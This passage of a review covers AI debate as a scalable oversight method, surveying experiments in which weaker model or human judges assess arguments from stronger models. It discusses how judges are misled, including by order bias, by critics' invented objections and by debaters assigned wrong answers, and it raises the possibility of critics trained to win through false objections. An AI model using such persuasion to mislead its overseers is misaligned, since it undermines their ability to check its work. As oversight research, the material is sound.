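|---|---|
| One round instead of three | No significant effect |
| A single draft of each argument instead of the most persuasive of four | No substantial reduction |
| Six worked examples in the judge's prompt | No significant improvement |
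| Debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously | No significant difference |
| Each question debated twice, with the answers in both orders | No significant difference in the average, slightly less variation |
| Judge reasons in writing before its verdict | No significant effect, or lower accuracy |

The results for rounds and drafts matter most for debate as a training method, because rebuttal is central to debate and choosing among drafts crudely imitates training. Kenton and colleagues called both results mildly negative signs for training, but added that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better than prompted ones did.

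The judges often preferred an answer because it came first or second, and did so more in debates than under the other procedures. Correcting for this by running each question in both orders did not change their average accuracy or remove the preference. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the order is enough for an experiment, which is true of the average. But a developer acting on individual verdicts would still have a judge whose decision can depend on which answer it read first.

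The result for written reasoning surprised Kenton and colleagues, since one would expect working through a problem to help on mathematics and logic. In the main experiments, the judges had given their verdicts at once, without doing so. The researchers proposed that a weak judge that reasons independently pays less attention to the stronger debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own, but they did not test this explanation.

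### More persuasive debaters

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate improves as debaters do by setting five debaters against each other: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the choice among four drafts. Each debate consisted of opening arguments only. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 pairings, and from the results the researchers computed two Elo ratings for each debater, one for defending the right answer and one for defending the wrong answer.

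All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, particularly on closed questions. This fits the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but a simpler explanation is that a judge who can see the whole question already leans towards the truth. The premise would have more support if the advantage of being right grew with the debaters' skill. It seemed to grow a little on extractive tasks but showed no clear trend on closed ones.

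Judge accuracy followed the same pattern, rising with the debaters' ratings on extractive tasks but changing little on closed ones, where the ratings were also closer together. Choosing among four drafts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without making verdicts significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a judge depends more on the debaters when they are its only source of information. If so, the steep gains from persuasive debaters in the earlier study of hidden stories are a poor basis for predicting results in mathematics.

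Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, and the researchers suspected that the judges were biased toward arguments from their own family of models. Such a bias would distort any experiment in which the judge and debaters come from the same company.

### When the stronger model argues for its own answer

In training, a model would give the answer it preferred, rather than being assigned the wrong one half the time, and the judge would have to decide whether to reward it. Open consultancy and open debate measure how well the judge makes that decision.

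Kenton and colleagues selected the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when it answered directly. In these transcripts, the model therefore defends an answer it would have given, though it had been told only to win.

In open consultancy, the judges accepted the model's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected somewhat more right answers and many more wrong ones, as they did on the extractive tasks. On closed questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both procedures, and the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

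A less accurate judge can give better rewards. If the model answers 1,000 closed questions and chooses correctly 84 per cent of the time, as in the study, it offers 840 right answers and 160 wrong ones. The acceptance rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern the study found.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 840 | 756 (90%) | 672 (80%) |
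| Wrong answers accepted, out of 160 | 144 (90%) | 72 (45%) |
| Correct verdicts, out of 1,000 | 772 | 760 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 16% | 9.7% |

Judge accuracy is 77.2 per cent in open consultancy and 76.0 per cent in open debate, yet the judge in open debate accepts half as many wrong answers. In open consultancy, the judge's verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because 16 per cent of the answers it accepts are wrong, the same share as before judging. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would be 84 per cent accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in either setting.

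Accuracy is misleading here because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 5.25 to 1. Rejecting one more percentage point of the right answers lowers accuracy as much as catching another 5.25 points of the wrong ones raises it. That ratio is lower on harder tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on only 71 per cent of the image questions, and at that rate the same invented judges would score about 67 per cent in open consultancy and 73 per cent in open debate. Debate's advantage over a single adviser should therefore grow as the supervised model's work becomes less reliable, provided the judge's acceptance rates stay the same.

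Judges' accuracy may change when a model chooses which answer to defend, because a model tends to make its mistakes on difficult questions. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the consultant would have chosen itself than wrong answers it was assigned. They attributed this to difficulty, because assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. Experiments with assigned answers therefore overstate how well a judge would catch a model's real mistakes.

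How much each kind of error matters depends on what the developer uses the judge for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that when the judge's verdicts serve as rewards, accepting wrong answers is the more serious error, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. But withholding rewards can also do harm. In the example, open debate leaves 168 good answers unrewarded instead of 84, and if these were mostly of one kind, training would discourage that kind of answer.

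### Which findings later experiments have retested

The 2024 results describe models that developers have long since replaced. Many of the questions researchers used in such tests have also become too easy. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that its models scored as high as the accuracy of the answer keys allowed on several sets of logic and coding problems, including the original ARC-AGI puzzles. It dropped other sets, such as APPS and BigCodeBench, because their answer keys were unreliable. Faulty keys are especially harmful in a test of judges, because a judge that correctly rejects a mislabelled answer is marked wrong.

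*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used harder problems and measured the ability gap directly. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles about coloured grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. The gaps were narrower on competitive programming problems, for instance 73.7 against 65.2 per cent for two sizes of Qwen3.5. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it, whereas in the open debates of 2024 the opponent always had to object.

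Compared with open consultancy, a harder baseline to beat than assigned consultancy, debate made judges significantly better at telling right answers from wrong in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often. In 2024, judges had caught more wrong answers only by also rejecting more right ones. The improvement since 2024 may come from better models, or from a critic that no longer has to attack answers it considers correct.

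In the online discussion of the results, one commenter objected to the critic's freedom to agree. The commenter thought this made the critic closer to a grader's aid than to an adversarial debater, and that scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The team accepted that its version was not adversarial. The result is therefore good evidence that criticism can help a weaker judge when nothing is hidden, but weaker evidence about debates in which each debater benefits when the other loses.

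The finding that extra rounds add little has held up, with one exception. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no measurable change when it removed the rebuttals. In the 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and found no benefit from a rebuttal with their ordinary judge. The rebuttal did help when they switched off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words.

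The same experiment casts doubt on the 2024 result about written reasoning. With one critique and no rebuttal, the weakened judge performed much worse than the ordinary one as debaters learned to persuade it. This is not an exact retest, because the judge lost most of its reply as well as its reasoning, and the debaters were being trained. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from the 2024 study that newer models judge as well without reasoning.

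In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) chose among drafts for both the proposer and the critic as a substitute for training them against each other, and measured whether the proposer's answers became more accurate. They considered success in such a test necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work. Kenton and colleagues (2026) reported that adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but optimising the critic to win added little.

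## When a weaker judge learns something from a debate

A judge gains from a debate only if it can use the arguments and could not have reached the answer without them. On the closed questions from 2024, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both less accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged debates between copies of itself, hardly needed them.

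A judge's accuracy before a debate is a poor guide to how much it will gain, so the best judge is not necessarily one that is moderately weaker than the debaters. Carro and colleagues showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to two judges that were each about 85 per cent accurate beforehand. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 79 per cent, though chance could explain the fall (*p* = 0.068).

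### Four explanations and the experiments that would separate them

The simplest explanation is that debate helps when the debaters can tell the judge something it has no other way of knowing. Two other explanations involve the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge. If the gap is too small, the judge already does about as well alone, and if it is too large, the judge cannot tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

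In 2024, Kenton and colleagues proposed a fourth explanation, that training may make a model good at answering questions but give it little practice at weighing two opposed arguments. Users mostly ask models questions, and the benchmarks that developers use to choose between training methods have the same form. A model might therefore judge debates badly even though it has the ability to judge them well. They did not test this hypothesis, but suggested that a little extra training on judging debates might reveal a benefit that did not appear in their experiments.

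Each explanation predicts a different result when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Show the judge everything the debaters can see | Debate stops helping |
| Gap too small | Give the same debates to a stronger judge | The gain shrinks because the judge does better alone |
| Gap too large | Give the same debates to a weaker judge | The gain shrinks because the judge cannot use the arguments |
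| Tuning | Train the judge on debates without improving its own answers | The gain grows |

More than one explanation can be true. Missing information explains much of the success on hidden stories, but it cannot explain a gain on a closed question.

### A proposer, a critic and five pairs of models

The most detailed evidence on closed questions comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In its debates, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic played by the same model commits to agreeing or disagreeing with it. The two then exchange arguments for two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The paper mainly compares debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

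The team used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where every cell of the answer grid must be correct. They chose tasks with reliable answer keys because of an earlier experiment on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, in which judges accepted 90 per cent of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to faulty tasks. In one, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test required nine, so two debaters who correctly defended a list of ten were both marked wrong.

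Most of the solutions were right, so judge accuracy would again have been misleading. The team used *macro-F1* instead, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For wrong answers, the F1 score is

F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *m* + *f*),

where *h* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *m* the number it accepts by mistake, and *f* the number of right answers it rejects by mistake. The score for right answers works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

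Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 70 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything | Discriminates a little |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| F1 for right answers | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| F1 for wrong answers | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The table shows how much debate changed macro-F1 in each of the five pairs, in points of 0.01. Only the first three gains are statistically significant.

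| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (*p* = 0.23) |
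| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (*p* = 0.93) |

The two null results rule out a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not a smaller one.

Most of the improvement came from false acceptances, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. These figures are shares of all verdicts, so the fall was larger as a share of wrong answers alone. About 26 per cent of the larger Qwen model's solutions were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly 60 per cent of those after consultancy and 33 per cent after debate.

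Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94 to 99 per cent of questions. The team therefore recommended a shorter procedure for labelling answers, consisting of an answer, one independent critique and a verdict. Their experiment could not show whether rebuttals are useful in training.

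Giving the judges more argument was not enough to help them. On the code problems, the team gave both Qwen judges a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. The larger judge did not improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse.

### What makes an advantage usable

The size of the ability gap does not explain which pairs gained. The larger Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more of the code problems than its judge did, and debate helped. The gap was 8.7 points for gpt-oss and 13.2 for the smaller Qwen pair, and debate helped neither.

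Being better at checking solutions than at writing them does not by itself predict whether a debater will help the judge. Every debater had this advantage, including those in the pairs where debate failed. They solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but correctly classified 76 to 91 per cent of proposed solutions. The judge's potential gain depends on how well the critic checks solutions compared with the judge, and a critic that checks better than it writes may still check no better than the judge.

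The team's explanation is that the critic must give the judge a *usable advantage*, which has two parts:

- The critic classifies answers better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer.
- The judge checks what the critic claims.

In the three pairs where the judge improved, the critic was clearly better than the judge. After the critic spoke, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the answer and 0.85 when it also saw the critic's first statement. In the other two pairs, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better, so the judge had little or nothing to gain from the critic's statements.

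The team measured the second part by having Claude Opus read samples of the judges' written reasoning and record whether each judge had done any checking of its own, such as working through the program on an example. The table covers only correct verdicts, and each range spans two versions of the procedure, one with the longer speeches and one without.

| Judge | Checked, no critic present | Checked, critic present |
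|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The last two judges often checked an answer when nobody disputed it, but much less often once a critic had spoken. They tended to treat the critic's statement as testimony to summarise and weigh against the proposer's.

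The tuning explanation predicts this drop, because these judges could evidently check a program but stopped doing so when the task took the form of a debate. But the drop may also occur because a weak model struggles with a longer and more confusing text. Kenton and colleagues found that putting six worked examples in the prompt brought no significant improvement, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format is not the whole problem, though training might still help.

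### Checking a claim and repeating it

Transcripts published with the study show the difference. In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree, a structure of *n* connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected a total as too small only if it was below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1.

Without a critic, the Qwen judge worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, marked each as correct, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the lower limit was wrong. The judge derived the correct limit itself and then tried an input that neither debater had mentioned, a tree of three points with a requested total of 3. Any such tree has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the judge correctly rejected the program because it should have reported that the task was impossible.

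On one puzzle, the judge even used an objection that the critic had dropped. A consultant had described a wrong grid as a pattern of copies and mirror images of the input, and Claude Opus 4.5 had accepted it after checking only rows that the consultant had already matched. In the debate, the critic complained that the grid contained the input more than once, then abandoned the point. The judge went back to it, saw that the input appears exactly once in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the grid.

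The gpt-oss judge missed an easier opportunity. The proposer's program printed 4 when the input was zero, but it should have printed 1. The critic named that input but misstated what the program would print. The judge then wrote a table claiming that the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program had no such rule, and tracing its three short lines would have shown the wrong output. The judge instead declared the critic mistaken, with a stated confidence of 0.99.

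Checking can also go wrong. In another debate, the proposer and the critic rightly agreed that a program was correct. The Qwen judge overruled them because it believed the program would overwrite the last item in a list, an error that the preceding line of code prevents. On the puzzles, a judge that accepted a wrong grid had nearly always adopted the proposer's rule and tested the grid against it instead of testing the rule against the examples. A critic may help mainly by giving the judge something else to test.

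Critics also sometimes raised false objections, disputing right answers in 0.8 to 1.7 per cent of puzzle debates and 3.0 to 10.7 per cent of code debates. The team attributed the difference to the fact that an invented account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that cannot run it, whereas a puzzle's worked examples quickly expose an invented rule.

### How much five pairs can show

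The researchers called usable advantage a well-supported hypothesis within their five pairs, not an established law. They also noted that the puzzles were much harder than the code problems, so they could not cleanly separate the critic's lead from broader differences in ability.

Also, in every pair, either the critic had a clear lead and the judge checked, or neither was true. The experiment therefore cannot show that both parts of the condition are necessary.

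The second part is especially uncertain from scores alone, because a judge that copied the critic's opinion would match the critic's macro-F1 without checking anything. In the Gemini pair, the critic wrongly endorsed 8.3 per cent of solutions and the judge wrongly accepted the same share. The evidence that the judges did more than copy comes from reviews of their reasoning. A single model, from the same family as one of the judges it rated, did these reviews, and no person has verified them. The gap between 82 and 16 per cent for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, but there is little reason to trust the exact rates.

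Whether a judge copies its critic or checks the critic's claims matters little while critics are mostly right. It would matter a great deal if a critic had learned to win by making false objections, because a judge that copied the critic would have no protection against them.

A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of a small gap between judge and debaters. The team kept the code debates of the larger Qwen pair and replaced the judge with a model the same size as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 with consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its macro-F1 with debate rose only from 0.83 to 0.84. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed a critic less.

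Part of debate's original advantage came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. When the team removed these and similar warnings, the original Qwen judge did better after consultancy and about the same after debate, which reduced debate's advantage to 7.3 points. The team considers this the more reliable estimate for that pair. With the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, the advantage fell to 1.9 points and was not statistically significant. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge do worse under every procedure, so there may be no single prompt that tests all judges fairly.

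A developer can still apply the idea without settling these questions. The team suggests testing the critic and the unaided judge on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, and using debate only if the critic classifies them better. This test requires verified answers to questions like those the judge will face, and such answers are hardest to obtain where supervision is most needed.

### Letting the debaters settle the question first

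If weak judges handle disputes badly, another solution is to give them fewer disputes. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two models that have given different answers try to agree. In each turn, both models look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and answers the question.

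The experiment paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one model in the pair had started with the right answer. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who do not see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
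| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant, without a judge | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues reported an average improvement of 12.9 per cent, which is the difference in percentage points between disagreement resolution and debate. The relative gain is about 26 per cent. The advantage over two independent consultants is only 5.1 points, and the judge would have done better by always siding with the more accurate model, if it had known which one that was.

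Debate was a weak baseline in this experiment. One of the two debaters was always right, so a judge that ignored the arguments and picked one of their answers at random would have scored 50 per cent. The rise from 19.6 to 49.2 per cent shows only that choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among all the options. The judges seem to have learned nothing from the content of the debates.

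The new procedure mostly avoids relying on the judge. Jiang and colleagues approximate its accuracy as

judge accuracy ≈ *P*(both models agree on the right answer) + *P*(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the judge's chance of picking the right side of a remaining dispute. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases. Replacing a judge that guesses (*q* = 0.5) with a perfect one (*q* = 1) would therefore add at most 2 points. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini adopted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether or not it was right.

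This is almost pure testimony. It works if the models are honest and usually correct each other, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but a mistake both models share goes uncorrected. Results also differed greatly between the two pairs of models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, and by 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude. With the latter pair, two independent consultants did better than both methods.

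In further tests with the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average from disagreement resolution, while stronger judges did 2.8 to 3.7 points better with debate. This fits the idea of usable advantage, because an open dispute helps only a judge that can examine it.

### When the gap widens

Supervision will get harder if models improve faster than their judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harder. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

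Judges' ratings rose with general ability on three of four question sets, while debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. Engels and colleagues had expected this for debaters, since a more able debater also faces a more able opponent. These results suggest that stronger debaters do not by themselves make a judge's task harder, and that the judge's own ability matters more. But the ratings reflect how often judges were right after a debate, not how much they learned from it, because a more able judge would also be right more often without a debate.

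Engels and colleagues then used these trends to predict the outcome of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. For a total gap of 400 rating points, at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers in about 91 per cent of comparisons, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time, even with the best number of steps. That is little better than chance, since a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time. Their estimates for three other oversight games were much lower, at 9.4 to 13.5 per cent, but this difference overstates debate's advantage because a random player in those games almost never wins.

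The prediction is uncertain because it goes well beyond the data. The general ratings of the models in the debate experiment spanned only 274 points, and the experiment used only 20 questions from each question set.

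## Whether a model judge can stand in for a person

Most of the experiments described so far used model judges as stand-ins for people. A researcher can test whether a model is a valid stand-in in three ways:

- *Similar accuracy*: the model is right about as often as people are.
- *Same direction of change*: if a debate makes people more accurate, it makes the model more accurate too.
- *Similar errors*: the model goes wrong on the same debates as people do.

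The right test depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Claiming that debate helps people requires that it change the model judge's accuracy in the same direction as people's. Estimating how reliable people would be also requires the model to be about as accurate as they are, and searching for false arguments that would fool people requires it to make similar errors.

Judges can be equally accurate but make different errors. In an invented example, a person and two models judge the same 100 debates, and each gets 70 right.

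| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person and model both right | 65 | 49 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 21 |
| Only the model right | 5 | 21 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 9 |
| Same verdict | 90 | 58 |

Model A repeats 25 of the person's 30 errors, and Model B repeats 9. Nine is what coincidence would produce, because two unrelated judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond coincidence:

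κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *o* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *e* the share expected by coincidence. Kappa is 0.76 for Model A and 0 for Model B. A developer who used Model B to look for debates that mislead people would find 30, of which 21 would not have misled this person, and would miss 21 that did.

### People and models on ten scientific topics

Carro and colleagues published the largest direct comparison in October 2026, as an extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as images of black holes and supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements, each with one true and one false statement.

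The false statement always fits the false general belief. On supersonic aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has built a reliable one. A person who believes this will probably also accept that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that the country banned such flights, which constrained an existing market.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the two statements over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to keep its arguments consistent with the general belief behind its statement. In one debate, the first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second replied that a government cannot ban something that "doesn't functionally exist".

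Participants stated their general belief, chose one of the two specific statements, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. Overall, about half held the false general belief. Where the split was uneven, the researchers randomly removed some responses from the larger group.

Of the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, 38 were right before and 53 were right after (*p* = 0.028). Of the 80 who questioned a consultant, 41 were right before and 39 were right after. The consultant group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, a larger increase than the debate group's, which rose from 58 to 68.

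In the debate group, 35 per cent of the people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 11 per cent of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. These rates would be equal if people were changing their minds at random, so chance does not fully explain the group's gain. In the consultancy group the rates were 41 and 44 per cent, which is what one would expect if people often gave in to the consultant whichever side it defended.

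The final accuracy was still low. People began below 50 per cent partly because the design balanced true and false general beliefs and paired each false belief with a statement that would appeal to those who held it. They ended only a little above 50 per cent, and a score of 53 out of 92 is consistent with guessing, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 67 per cent.

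Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements, then also answered a question about a different pair from the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the debated pair and 58.4 per cent on the other pair. Neither figure was significantly better than chance, though Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

### Why the models' accuracy changed less

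Five commercial models also judged the debates without being given any belief. The last two columns of the table follow from how often judges changed their answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% (13 of 30) | 1% (2 of 168) |
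| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% (6 of 14) | 0% (0 of 184) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% (10 of 16) | 6% (11 of 180) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% (8 of 27) | 6% (11 of 171) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18% (5 of 28) | 10% (17 of 162) |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.044).

The paper's title claims that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The fourth column contradicts the second half of that claim. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than people did, and GPT-4o corrected nearly as large a share. Their overall accuracy moved little because they had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. If *a* is the accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, and *l* the share of right answers lost, then

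change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *al*.

With the rates observed in people, debate raises accuracy for a judge who starts below about 77 per cent and lowers it for one who starts higher. A judge who started at 85 per cent would lose nearly 4 points. The rates would probably differ for such a judge, though, because a better-informed person should be harder to talk out of a right answer. The models' correction rates are also uncertain, because each rests on 14 to 30 wrong answers, and each pair of statements counts twice because the models saw every debate in both orders. Even so, people and models started so far apart in accuracy that their relative gains are a poor measure of how well they use a debate.

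All five models also fail the accuracy test, because they ended far more accurate than people. Even Claude Sonnet 4 was 21 points ahead after its accuracy fell. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably learned the relevant facts in training. If so, a person who had never heard of Concorde faced an information gap that the models did not, although both read the same transcript.

Three small open models were less accurate after a debate. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.4 to 62.8 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2 to 58.6, and Gemma 3 4B from 72.3 to 47.5. Only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. These results fit *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reported that debate helped only judges above some threshold of ability.

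Qwen's accuracy after the debate was within a point of people's. People had improved to reach that level, while Qwen's measured accuracy had fallen, though that drop may not be real. A researcher who measured accuracy only after the debate would have called Qwen an excellent stand-in.

Much of the open models' loss came from favouring whichever argument they read first. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the debater with the true statement came first, and 42.4 per cent when it came second. The figures for Gemma were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

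### Beliefs assigned by a prompt

Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief into each model's instructions to bring the models' starting accuracy closer to people's. Half of the runs used the true belief and half used the false one. The table shows judges with the false belief.

| Judge with the false general belief | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
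| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

People improved most, but there were only 45 of them and their gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.163). Two models moved further towards the false answer.

These rows are hard to interpret because a model told to hold a belief may just be playing a part. Carro and colleagues told each model to answer authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to revise its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that these instructions may conflict. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 85 per cent of the time before any debate. Its fall to 5.6 per cent is more likely to have happened because it followed the first instruction than because a false argument persuaded it.

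The assigned beliefs were also more rigid than real ones, so debate had firmer beliefs to overcome in the models. Before the debate, the models' specific answers matched their assigned general belief 87 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched their own general belief 67 per cent of the time. On the open models, the researchers also tried detailed personas and direct changes to internal activations. Starting accuracy differed between these methods, but debate lowered average accuracy by a similar 8 to 11 points under each.

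With true and false assigned beliefs combined, two models improved significantly. GPT-4o rose from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent (*p* = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent (*p* < 0.001). Both started near chance, as people did, but improved less than people. "Mixed", the abstract's word for the weaker models' results, is a better description than the paper's title.

The size of the ability gap is also uncertain. Carro and colleagues did not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would itself pick the true statement, and they acknowledge that the gap was narrow for the commercial models. A judge that is right 93 per cent of the time on its own may know these facts as well as the debaters do, in which case they have no extra knowledge to give it. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have domain experts verify them.

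### Panels, votes and confidence

A supervisor might rely on several judges, and experiments with stand-in judges could help decide how to combine their verdicts. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted their votes afterwards. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's stated confidence, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. Both gains were statistically significant (*p* = 0.028).

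Part of this gain is a mathematical effect of voting. If three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three judges make independent errors and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 65 per cent of the time. That figure falls to about 35 per cent if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes a shift in judge accuracy from below 50 per cent to above it look larger. The effect is weaker in practice because judges who have read the same debate are unlikely to make fully independent errors.

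Discussion did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In a separate condition, small groups read the debate and then talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people deliberated with two models instead of other people, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not significant either.

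The researchers assigned a belief to each judge on the model panels so that either the true or the false belief had a majority of one. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a simple vote was right 50.5 per cent of the time before the debate and 53.8 per cent after it, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. When most of the copies held the false belief, the vote was right 12.1 per cent of the time both before and after the debate. Groups of people who mostly held the false belief improved from 19.4 to 41.7 per cent, though this gain was not statistically significant on its own.

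Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (*p* = 0.022). In discussions without that requirement, copies in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive in such panels, but the difference between these two rates was not significant after statistical correction.

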